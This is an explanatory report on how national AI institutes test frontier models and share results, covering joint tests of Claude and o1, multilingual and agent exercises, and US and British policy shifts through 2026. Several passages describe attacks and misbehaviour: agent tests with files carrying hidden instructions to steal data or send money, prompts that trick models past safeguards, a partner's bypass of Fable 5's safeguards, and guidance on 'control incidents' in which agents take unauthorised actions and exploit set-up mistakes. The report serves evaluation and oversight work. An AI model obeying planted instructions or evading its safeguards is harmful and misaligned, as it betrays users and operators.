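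The institutes tested the upgraded Claude again as a comparison model when they tested o1, so its two sets of scores show how stable the results were. Its score rose from 32.5% to 35% on the American hacking challenges and from 36% to 46% on AISI's apprentice-level tasks. AISI counted only 14 such tasks in the first report and 13 in the second, so one task was worth seven or eight points. On the machine-learning tasks, Claude averaged 57% in the first report, but no comparison model, including Claude, averaged more than 49% in the second. Between the reports, the US institute had raised the limit on messages from 60 to 100 and the number of attempts from five to ten, and had limited the time that tools could run, while Claude itself had probably not got worse. Since one institute's figures for one model can change this much in two months, a foreign government should be wary of comparing figures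 from two institutes without reading their methods.

The institutes acknowledged limits to the tests. They had access to the models for only a limited time and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so the models might have done better with more resources. They had tuned their agents specifically for Claude during the first test, which could make competing models look weaker than they were. The o1 they tested lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public version. The institutes warned readers in their reports not to treat the results as a sign that either model was safe to release.

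At a more basic level, the division of work limited how far the institutes could check each other's results. Both tested hacking, but with different tasks, so the American results could not have revealed a mistake in the British ones. AISI withheld its biology findings from both reports, so there was no comparison in that area. For o1, experts from the National Security Agency and other federal bodies helped the US institute by reading transcripts of the model's hacking attempts and giving opinions on its strengths and weaknesses. A partner government could read those opinions, but it would have to take some of the expertise behind them on trust.

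Both reports came out after the models had launched, the first four weeks after Anthropic released Claude and the second about two weeks after OpenAI released o1. The companies had the findings before release, however, so the tests could still have led to changes. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* and OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) both mention the joint test, but the latter says the institutes' evaluations are "not included in this report".

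### The Network's three exercises

The Network ran its first joint exercise for its launch in November 2024. According to the US government's announcement, experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore led it. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta had released four months earlier. The tests covered general academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and whether the model invented details that were not in a text it had been given. The exercise was a pilot to prepare for larger ones.

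The second exercise, in 2025, tested the safety of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The English set had 699 prompts, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. The prompts in the last category came from CyberSecEval, which Meta built to test language models for cybersecurity weaknesses.

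Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, its open-source testing toolkit, and a third model graded the answers. People at the participating institutes then read the answers in their own languages and marked where they disagreed with the grader. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on slightly different computing set-ups to see whether that affected the results. This was one of the few times one member repeated another's measurement.

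Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, even in widely spoken languages such as Mandarin and Japanese, but both models stayed within about 10–15% of their English results. Protection was weakest against trick prompts and strongest for intellectual property. Some responses were hard to score. In Malay, Telugu and some other languages, a model would begin with a warning but then give part of the harmful instructions. Refusals in Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi tended to be indirect, because a flat refusal would sound rude, and a grader looking for a plain "no" might miss them. Vij and colleagues conclude that a model can do the initial grading but that people still need to check its work.

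The exercise had few human graders for most languages, and the published results rest on a single run. The participants also found literal translation inadequate, since a Japanese prompt full of English names does not properly test Japanese. However, a smaller experiment points in the same direction. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes giving a small Llama model 75 harmful requests in each of six languages: English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and between five and eight in each of the other languages. The size of the gap is uncertain, because zero out of 75 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, and both the translation and the grading were automatic.

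The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents instead of chatbots and had the same participants as the second, except the United States. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, led by Singapore, and one on cybersecurity, led by Britain. The first strand used nine languages, adding Hindi and dropping Cantonese and Malay. Half of its 158 tasks covered fraud and half covered leaks. The team took most of the tasks from public collections and adapted them for agents, for example by changing "how can I do this?" to "do this for me". Kenya wrote ten new ones.

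The agents used simulated tools, so no real money or passwords were at risk. Some tasks were openly criminal, and an agent passed if it refused. In other tasks, the user asked for something harmless, but a file contained hidden instructions to steal data or send money to a stranger. An agent passed if it ignored those instructions, and failed if it obeyed them or refused the harmless task.

An agent could also fail some other harmless tasks because it did not understand them or could not use the tools, so the pass rate measures competence as well as safety. A model that is weak in Kiswahili could score badly in that language without being any more willing to leak a password, and a government that saw only the pass rate might mistake this for a safety problem. The team separately recorded whether each agent's output was comprehensible and logically consistent, which helps to distinguish a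 lack of competence from unsafe behaviour.

Seah and colleagues say the purpose was to learn how to test agents, and the models' scores were secondary. Some difficulties would not have come up with a chatbot. Translating a task was fairly easy, but the participants also had to discuss which parts of the tools' code to translate, and settled on following programmers' normal habits in each language. France and Korea also ran their own variations. The British strand included separate analyses of prompt changes and of bugs in the virtual machines where the agents worked.

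#### Whether any exercise needed an unreleased model

None of the Network's three exercises appears to have used a model that required special access. The first two used Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which were all available to download. In the third, an open-weight model and a larger closed model acted as agents. Seah and colleagues do not name these two models, which they chose for variety in size and openness, and they mention no special access to either.

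The members therefore depended very little on developers. No company could have stopped the tests on downloaded models, and an ordinary customer account may have been enough to test the closed one. Its developer could still have closed the account or retired the model before anyone repeated the test. The members had this independence because of the models they chose, so the exercises don't show what would happen if a developer let some members test an unreleased model and excluded others. The American and British tests are better evidence of this, and both went ahead only because Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the two governments access.

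Participants did not all have equal control, even when they worked without developers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, which classifies each exercise by who controlled it, reports that Kenya did not choose the models or define the measures in the multilingual test.

### What the members have agreed about method

In late 2025 the Network's members met in San Diego, and in February 2026 they published a list of points they agreed on. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should decide what a test is for before designing it and describe the method fully enough for others to repeat it. They should check for faults, for example by reading transcripts, and state how uncertain the results are. They should also report each test separately, in terms a non-specialist can follow, and consider how a model performs in different languages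 and cultures.

The members also agreed that the settings should suit the purpose. An institute that wants to know the most a model can do should give it better tools and prompts than an institute interested in ordinary use. This is sensible, but two institutes can then follow every principle and still publish very different numbers. In the invented example above, both institutes could comply while one reported 75% and the other 30%, though a reader could at least work out why the results differed.

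The Seoul guidance of July 2026 is more specific. According to the AI Security Institute, it builds on a NIST publication and covers scoring criteria as well as settings. It does not require any government to accept a result that meets it.

The members still disagree about whether every test should rest on a "risk model", an explanation of how the ability being measured could lead to real-world harm. This matters for tests like the American ones in biology, which covered practical laboratory questions. The US institute acknowledged that it was uncertain what o1's scores implied about actual danger, and a foreign minister would want to know about that uncertainty before treating a high score as a warning about biological weapons. The members also disagree about how flexible a common report template should be, what to do first when money is short, and how to test a complete product rather than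 the model inside it.

Singapore and France have since proposed answers to two of these questions. Singapore's institute recommends that evaluators build realistic environments for testing products and judge how a system reached its result as well as the result. France's INESIA advises evaluators to ask first which decision a test could change, then begin with light tests and go deeper only where those find something. This is useful advice for an institute with a small staff, although light tests miss more than deeper ones.

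### What institutes can share

A test involves several kinds of information, some much more sensitive than others. A score of 45% on a set of hacking challenges reveals little, but a prompt that persuaded a model to explain a dangerous experiment could help anyone who read it. The tasks lose their value if they leak into training data, because a model may then have memorised the answers. A test can also expose the developer's trade secrets, such as how it trained the model or how its safeguards work.

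Canada's institute recommends being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method while practising "selective disclosure", in which evaluators withhold dangerous datasets and the details of successful attacks on safeguards. AISI did something similar in the joint reports of 2024, publishing scores, difficulty levels and short descriptions of some private tasks, but not the full set of tasks. Other institutes could see what it had measured but could not repeat the whole test, which is hard to reconcile with the Network's principle that others should be able to replicate a result. One solution would be to give a trusted partner the tasks in confidence.

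*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) is the most detailed public proposal for deciding what to give the other members. Thurnherr assigns information to one of three levels of sharing, based on whether it includes a company's secrets and whether a leak could make AI systems more capable or threaten national security.

| Information | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Lessons about running an institute, standards for tests and risk management, testing software, definitions of AI incidents | Share with the whole Network by default |
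| Early research, forecasts and risk estimates, detailed test methods, and results that the institute shares after a model's release | Decide case by case |
| Results before a model's release, access to unreleased models, developers' secrets such as the weights, and reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Do not share with the whole Network by default, though trusted allies may receive some of it |

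Thurnherr argues that sharing would benefit Britain and the United States as well as the recipients. More institutes could contribute to common research, companies would face fewer conflicting demands, and other countries would have more reason to trust the two that see the models first. Some sharing has already happened, as when the US institute used Inspect, AISI's testing software, to run its hacking tests in 2024.

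She also identifies less obvious drawbacks. If every institute adopts the same methods, they may all miss the same problems, so some duplication is useful. Institutes may also find it harder to abandon a poor approach after persuading ten governments to use it.

Thurnherr's proposal is cautious about sharing results before a model's launch, though these are probably what other members want most. Early results could help a country warn its banks or hospitals. Later results would still help them defend themselves, but by then attackers may have the model too. She is cautious largely because companies give access voluntarily, and a company that sees its results circulating among ten governments may refuse to supply its next model. Thurnherr accepts that this reason would weaken if the institutes gained legal power to demand information. An institute could also specify in its agreement with the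 developer which governments may receive results and when, but the risk of leaks would still grow with every recipient.

The framework also treats Britain and the United States as having equal access to new models. That was reasonable in 2024, when both countries tested Claude and o1 before release. Since Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September 2026, Britain has had its own reasons to want test results from the United States.

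#### Limits on who may receive results

British law may soon restrict some transfers of information abroad. In October 2026 the government proposed changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would limit international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States), according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. If a similar list applied to the Network, it would include Australia, Canada, the EU, France and the United States but leave out Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

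It is unclear whether the restriction would cover AISI's test results, since the bill concerns cyber security, and Parliament had not yet passed the changes. If the restriction did cover them, Singapore could lead a joint exercise with Britain and still be ineligible to receive some of what AISI learned about hacking. AISI would then need to sort its findings by subject and recipient each time before sharing them.

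Formal channels for such exchanges are weak in most countries. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of frontier AI. It found particularly clear gaps in the exchange of risk information across borders. Fewer than 30% of the countries had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report used public sources, so it would miss confidential exchanges between allies. It calls for countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and others can review it. Zeng leads an AI safety institute in Beijing, which suggests some interest in comparable testing in China, though China is outside the Network.

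### Relying on another country's result

A country with few testers could save a lot of work by accepting an ally's results. Governments do this formally in other fields through mutual recognition agreements, in which each side treats the other's tests as equivalent to its own. The Network's members do not appear to have such an agreement for AI models. The Network's published principles would help a government judge a foreign result, but that government would still decide whether to accept it.

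How much it needs to know depends on what the result says. If AISI reports that a model broke into a simulated network, Japan can act on the warning without repeating the test, provided that it trusts AISI to have recorded the event correctly. Since a failure is less conclusive than a success, a government that wants to rely on a reassuring result needs considerably more detail:

- It needs the exact version of the model, the date of the test and the state of the safeguards. The o1 that the two institutes tested was an early version that struggled with tools, and they made no claims about later ones.
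- It should ask for the prompts, tools, time limits, number of attempts and scoring rule, along with the scores of a few well-known models under the same conditions. If its own institute has tested those models, it can see whether the foreign institute's numbers tend to run high or low.
- It has to know who could influence the report. The developer may have limited the questions or removed passages, and the testing government may have kept back a whole subject, as AISI did with biology.
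- It also needs some evidence that the result applies at home. A model that refuses dangerous requests in English may be less careful in Korean or Kiswahili.

Results on safeguards are the hardest to transfer between countries because governments disagree about what a model should refuse. NIST noted in its summary of the Claude test that ideas of acceptable use differ between jurisdictions, including the United States and Britain. A model could therefore pass an American test of harmful answers and fail a British one while behaving the same way in both. Results on hacking are easier to transfer because computer networks in different countries have much the same weaknesses.

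A partner with limited resources could ask for a sample of the transcripts to see whether the model failed at the task or merely had trouble with the tools. After the model is released, the partner could repeat a few of the tests and compare the scores, as Japan and Australia did with part of Singapore's work. If the scores match, the partner would have more reason to trust the same institute's next pre-release result, which it will not be able to check in time.

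## When a government changes its own institute's mandate

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in the summer of 2026 the American and British institutes still had a memorandum on sharing research and model testing. By then the American institute had a new name and new instructions, had lost one director after four days and was about to lose another, and was under orders to stop publishing its assessments of models. None of these changes required amending the memorandum. A government can change how useful cooperation with its institute is by changing the institute itself, and foreign partners may have to infer what has happened from small signs.

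| Change at home | What a partner would probably notice first |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The institute loses interest in some subjects, while its work on others continues as before |
| Budget | Replies take longer, tests get shorter and familiar staff leave |
| Leadership | Routine work continues, but nobody will approve anything new |
| Legal basis | Nothing, until ministers reorganise or close the institute and no law stands in their way |
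| Permission to take part abroad | The institute is missing from a meeting or a joint test, perhaps without explanation |

Signs of a changed mandate are easy to misread. An institute that misses a joint test may be short of staff, or its government may have told it not to take part. A new name attracts far more attention than either, although it may change very little.

### The American institute's new name and its old work

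Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and within a week revoked the AI policies of his predecessor, Joe Biden. Biden's executive order had led to the creation of the US AI Safety Institute, which remained part of NIST and kept its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes his promise that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone.

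The old institute's stated aims included safety benchmarks and standards for transparency and reliability. Lutnick's department told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers, help companies write voluntary standards, and lead unclassified evaluations of national-security risks. It also asked CAISI to examine foreign models for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and other malicious behaviour. A month later, the government's AI Action Plan gave CAISI the lead on national-security assessments of models and a place in a wider "AI evaluations ecosystem", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

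The institute's work changed less than the official language. Its 2024 tests had mostly covered biology, hacking, AI development and safeguards. In May 2026 Tom's Hardware described its core function, testing frontier models for risks involving cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, as largely the same. A British specialist in hacking tests would still have had plenty to discuss with CAISI, but someone interested in whether ordinary AI products are reliable would probably have had less.

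The United States did not take part in the Network's third joint exercise, the first on AI agents, in July 2025. This was the month after the renaming, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the new mandate was the reason. There appears to be no public explanation, so partners can't tell whether the cause was policy, staffing or a lack of interest in the subject. The United States did not leave the Network. The British government still listed it as a member in December 2025, and in February 2026 NIST announced that CAISI would go on promoting American interests there.

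### The end of published assessments

The change that mattered most to outsiders came in June 2026, a year after the renaming. Administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order. The Wall Street Journal, in a report reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, attributed this to people familiar with the matter, who said CAISI was still testing models internally and coordinating with other agencies. Officials had also made CAISI take down its announcement of the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

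A partner with a confidential channel to CAISI could in principle still receive its findings, but governments that had relied on its public reports could not, and they had no way of knowing whether better-connected countries were still getting them. Analysts told the Journal that CAISI was unlikely to keep sharing findings with the public and other researchers if the security agencies gained more control.

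The halt was supposed to last while officials implemented the order, but it continued after they finished the testing framework in August. Members of Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped. In November, the centre was still not publishing its research, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

On 16 October, however, it joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in issuing ten recommended practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's rules or security measures. They advise operators to assume that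 agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. This guidance is useful to any foreign institute that runs agent tests, but it can't replace test results.

The October document gave the centre yet another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CAISI was renamed after Trump ordered federal agencies in late September to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". For now, the order defines the new term as covering the same technologies as the old one, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Of the changes to the centre, the new name probably matters least to foreign partners.

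### Directors, money and influence

In April 2026 the Commerce Department put Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, in charge of CAISI. The White House asked him to resign four days after he started. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was then in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons.

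Few people know how to test frontier models without having worked for a company that builds them. Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, previously worked at OpenAI. One can reasonably argue that a developer's former employee should not run tests of that developer's models, but Burns had already given up his Anthropic shares. If the government rejects candidates for having worked at a company that has fallen out with the White House, it will have trouble finding people whom foreign specialists respect.

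His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites a department official who said that everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head and was still doing both jobs in November. CAISI continued to test models throughout, so partners could keep working with its technical staff. Negotiating a new joint programme would have been harder with an acting director who might soon be replaced.

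CAISI also has much less money than its British counterpart, AISI. The two available comparisons differ mostly in what they count. ABC News gives CAISI's annual allocation as $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, which includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and reports that AISI has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

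The difference may be visible in the results. Transformer points out that the developers' technical reports for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings to the companies in confidence, and in 2025 it found two serious weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent. Still, a government with only two AI specialists would have reason to second them to AISI rather than CAISI.

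Even good test results may have little effect on policy. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's newest models a few days before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on them, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what the models could do. But Transformer concludes that CAISI played only a minor part in the decision, which emerged from a struggle between the president's advisers and several business leaders. CAISI's technical staff therefore can't tell a partner much about how Washington will react to a dangerous model.

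In the autumn, officials at the centre were asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry, while others hope the arrangement will bring the centre more attention and money. The critics' concern gained some support in October, when Senator Ron Wyden's office (2026) released a letter accusing the Commerce Department of quietly removing an explicit ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. Wyden is a Democratic opponent of the administration, and his letter is mostly about the census and economic statistics. But the department also oversees NIST, so a foreign government that receives a reassuring result from the centre can no longer point to that ban as protection for the scientists who produced it.

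### The order on pre-release review

In the spring of 2026 the administration considered going well beyond voluntary agreements. Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible executive order. An early draft would have required government review of models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

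By late May the review had become voluntary. Under the draft, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony, then cancelled it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign against the draft by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China.

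He signed a similar order on 2 June, with the 90 days cut to 30. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with several steps:

1. Government agencies develop a classified set of tests for advanced hacking abilities and decide what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting other officials.
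3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
4. The developer and the government together choose which partners get the model early.

The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. It does not mention CAISI. The agencies must consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, but the treasury secretary, the NSA and CISA lead the work. According to the Journal, some officials complained that the order asked a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. OpenAI also lobbied to preserve CAISI's powers.

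A foreign institute could therefore have to deal with an intelligence agency instead of a civilian one. Britain is probably well placed, because its own intelligence services have worked with the NSA for decades and AISI's former interim director came from one of them. Kenya's officials have no comparable relationship. The classified tests also make it harder for anyone outside the American government to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, or to repeat the measurement.

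The order drew opposite criticisms. Senator Bernie Sanders argued that a voluntary scheme would do almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called its voluntary character a "fiction" and feared that officials would use it to gain wider control over AI. Later events partly support both. Developers can still legally refuse to take part, but Transformer reports that the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, so companies may not feel free to decline an invitation from the NSA.

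By December the order had produced two visible results. One was Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House launched in July to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that it is separate from the process for testing models. The other was the voluntary testing framework, which officials finished in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still secret on 10 September. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies had joined, so it is unclear how many of the important American models the framework covers.

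### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company signatories included Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The accord is voluntary, and its supporters call it "morally binding". Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) lists the main commitments. Companies are to monitor their models' abilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) during training and use, pay for independent external assessments, and set up independent board committees to receive the results and ensure managers fix any problems.

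These measures are sensible for a company that wants to manage its own risks, but they help government institutes, American or foreign, much less, because the companies choose the assessors and the reports go to the companies' boards. A foreign institute would benefit only if a company decided to share a report. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had already promised to give outside evaluators wide access, so the accord's main achievement may have been to bring in firms such as Meta and xAI, which had made no such promise.

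By November the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were keeping their word. Trump had meanwhile created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and given it 120 days to make recommendations on risks and the federal response. The force began work in October, so its recommendations were not due until early 2027. Its subjects included how AI companies report hacks and breaches.

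### Why Congress has not given CAISI a legal basis

No law requires the United States to have an institute that tests AI models. Congress funds CAISI each year, but the administration can rename it, change its duties or replace its director at will. Some legislators have been trying to change this, and Transformer describes two proposals from 2026.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's present duties into law, raise its funding to $20 million a year and order a study of whether it should leave NIST. A House committee revised the bill in June. Members had hoped for more money, but a procedural rule capped the amount. The Great American AI Act, a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million and move CAISI out of NIST. It would also have CAISI license independent organisations to audit frontier models. Developers would have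 to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its advice. The draft also limited the states' power to pass their own AI laws, and most Democrats objected to how broad those limits were.

Neither proposal appears to have become law by December 2026. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November's elections and take control in January 2027, when any bills that haven't passed will lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting another AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, and might go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Voters had shown a strong interest in AI, but committee leaders were already competing over who would handle it.

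A statute would make it harder for a president to abolish CAISI, and it might help the centre recruit people who want a secure job. It would not necessarily have prevented the events of 2026, because a law can establish an institute and still let the administration choose its director and decide what it publishes. Partners would gain more from specific protections, such as a fixed term for the director or a duty to publish assessments after a model's release, than from a statute alone.

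### Britain's changes

Britain was the first to rename its institute, changing the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* links the new name to a focus on national security. This was a smaller change than the new name suggested, because the government had cited secret knowledge of weapons as a reason for the institute from the start, and AISI's tests in 2024 had already included hacking and biology. Later in 2025 the institute led the cybersecurity part of the Network's third exercise, so partners would have found it at least as active as before.

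Like CAISI, AISI is legally weak because it has no statute of its own, though there are proposals for a British regulator. In July 2026, ministers moved it from one department to another without needing permission from anyone abroad. By September 2026, Henry de Zoete had replaced Adam Beaumont, who was interim director in late 2025.

AISI is also close to the centre of government, and critics of the new American arrangement worry about that kind of closeness. It belongs to the Cabinet Office, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer treats these links as a source of influence, because AISI's findings reach regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre. Unlike its American counterpart, AISI has kept publishing. Its unflattering results on GPT-6 Astra are some evidence that ministers were not suppressing its work, though there would be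 less reason for confidence if such reports stopped.

On 24 October the British government promised AISI a further £120 million, along with £100 million for a new laboratory to detect and track biological threats. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the announcement came shortly before the annual budget, amid alarm over security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It is unclear how many years the £120 million has to cover, but even over five years it would add £24 million a year, more than twice CAISI's regular annual funding. By December the money was too recent to have had much effect on testing, and it was not yet known whether it would lead to more joint work with partners.

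### The Network's new name

The Network dropped the word "safety" when it took its present name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. As the new coordinator, Britain could help shape the group's methods but had no authority over other members.

One interpretation is that the members were retreating from safety. MLex's headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025), emphasises the missing word. Britain and the United States had both removed it from their institutes' names earlier that year, and the American government had openly attacked the old approach. The Network's founding mission had also been broader. A group that concentrates on measurement can become very good at it without ever discussing which results should worry a government.

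The other interpretation is that narrowing the group's purpose kept all its members in. A US administration hostile to AI regulation could hardly object to better measurement, which is NIST's traditional work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed all ten founding members, including the United States, when it announced the change. It said the new name reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and did not mention any American objection. It is therefore plausible that the members chose the name to keep the United States involved, but this is a guess about their motives.

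The members' later actions fit the second interpretation better. Their February 2026 principles and July guidance dealt with method, but the principles kept some of the broader mission by covering different languages and cultures. The members gave up little practical work when they dropped the old name, because their joint exercises had always been mainly about how to test models and they had never had the power to stop a dangerous one.

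The retreat was real in one respect, however, because the members still could not agree whether every test needs a risk model, and the new name makes it easier to leave that question open. Keeping the United States in the Network also guaranteed little. While still a member, it missed a joint exercise and, from June 2026, withheld its assessments of models from the public.

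## When the developer's home government restricts foreign testing

CAISI's silence from June 2026 made foreign institutes more dependent on their own tests, which required developers to keep supplying models. The US government interfered with this supply twice that year. In June it used export controls to block foreigners' access to two Anthropic models for eighteen days. In September it reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from Britain's AISI until American officials had tested them. Only the June order had legal force, but AISI probably lost less from it because it had tested both models before their launch.

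### How a government can restrict access

| Means | How it works | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Informal request | Officials ask the developer to hold a model back | None, though a developer that refuses may anger a powerful customer and regulator |
| Condition in an agreement | The developer agrees that the government will test first, or will help choose who else gets the model | None in a voluntary memorandum, but a court could enforce it in a contract |
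| Export control | The developer needs a licence before it gives a foreigner the model | Binding, with civil and criminal penalties |
| Classification | Officials make test methods or results secret | Binding on anyone with authorised access to the secrets, but it usually doesn't cover the model itself |

A government request can be effective without a law behind it. In June 2026, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but said it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). By mid-July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

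The executive order of 2 June includes a condition that developers in the voluntary scheme choose their early partners together with officials, which gives Washington a say in whether AISI is one of them. The agreements that CAISI renegotiated in 2026 might include a similar condition.

Export controls are the strongest of the four. The Commerce Department normally publishes a list of goods, software and technology that companies need a licence to send abroad. It can also require a single company to get a licence for particular transactions by sending it an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect without a new public rule. US law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so a British tester can need a licence whether they are in London or visiting the developer's office in California.

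Long-standing US rules let officials classify information that the government owns, produces or controls, which would not normally include a company's own model. But officials can classify what they learn by testing the model, and the hacking tests under the June order are already secret. A developer's employees who saw the results under a security clearance could face prosecution for telling AISI about them, even if the company were free to hand over the model. There is no public sign that officials have used classification to keep a model from AISI, and classification probably threatens the sharing of results more than access to models.

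### The June block on foreign nationals

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg's journalists saw a copy and described it in *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, published by Business Standard. In it, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company to obtain an individual licence before it gave Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

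Gold reports that the government acted after a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, found a way to bypass the extra safeguards that separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5. Anthropic disputed how serious this was. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had watched a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor software flaws that were already known. It also said that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass.

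The letter applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company said it could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. Fable 5 remained under full control. On 30 June, after a review, the department lifted the controls on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, which is probably why some accounts date the end of the block to July.

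Bloomberg was almost certainly referring to this event in September when it wrote that the government had earlier blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 was also the same event. There appears to have been only one such order, and it covered both models. Bloomberg's wording is slightly misleading, because Anthropic had already released the models when the letter arrived.

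#### What the block meant for AISI

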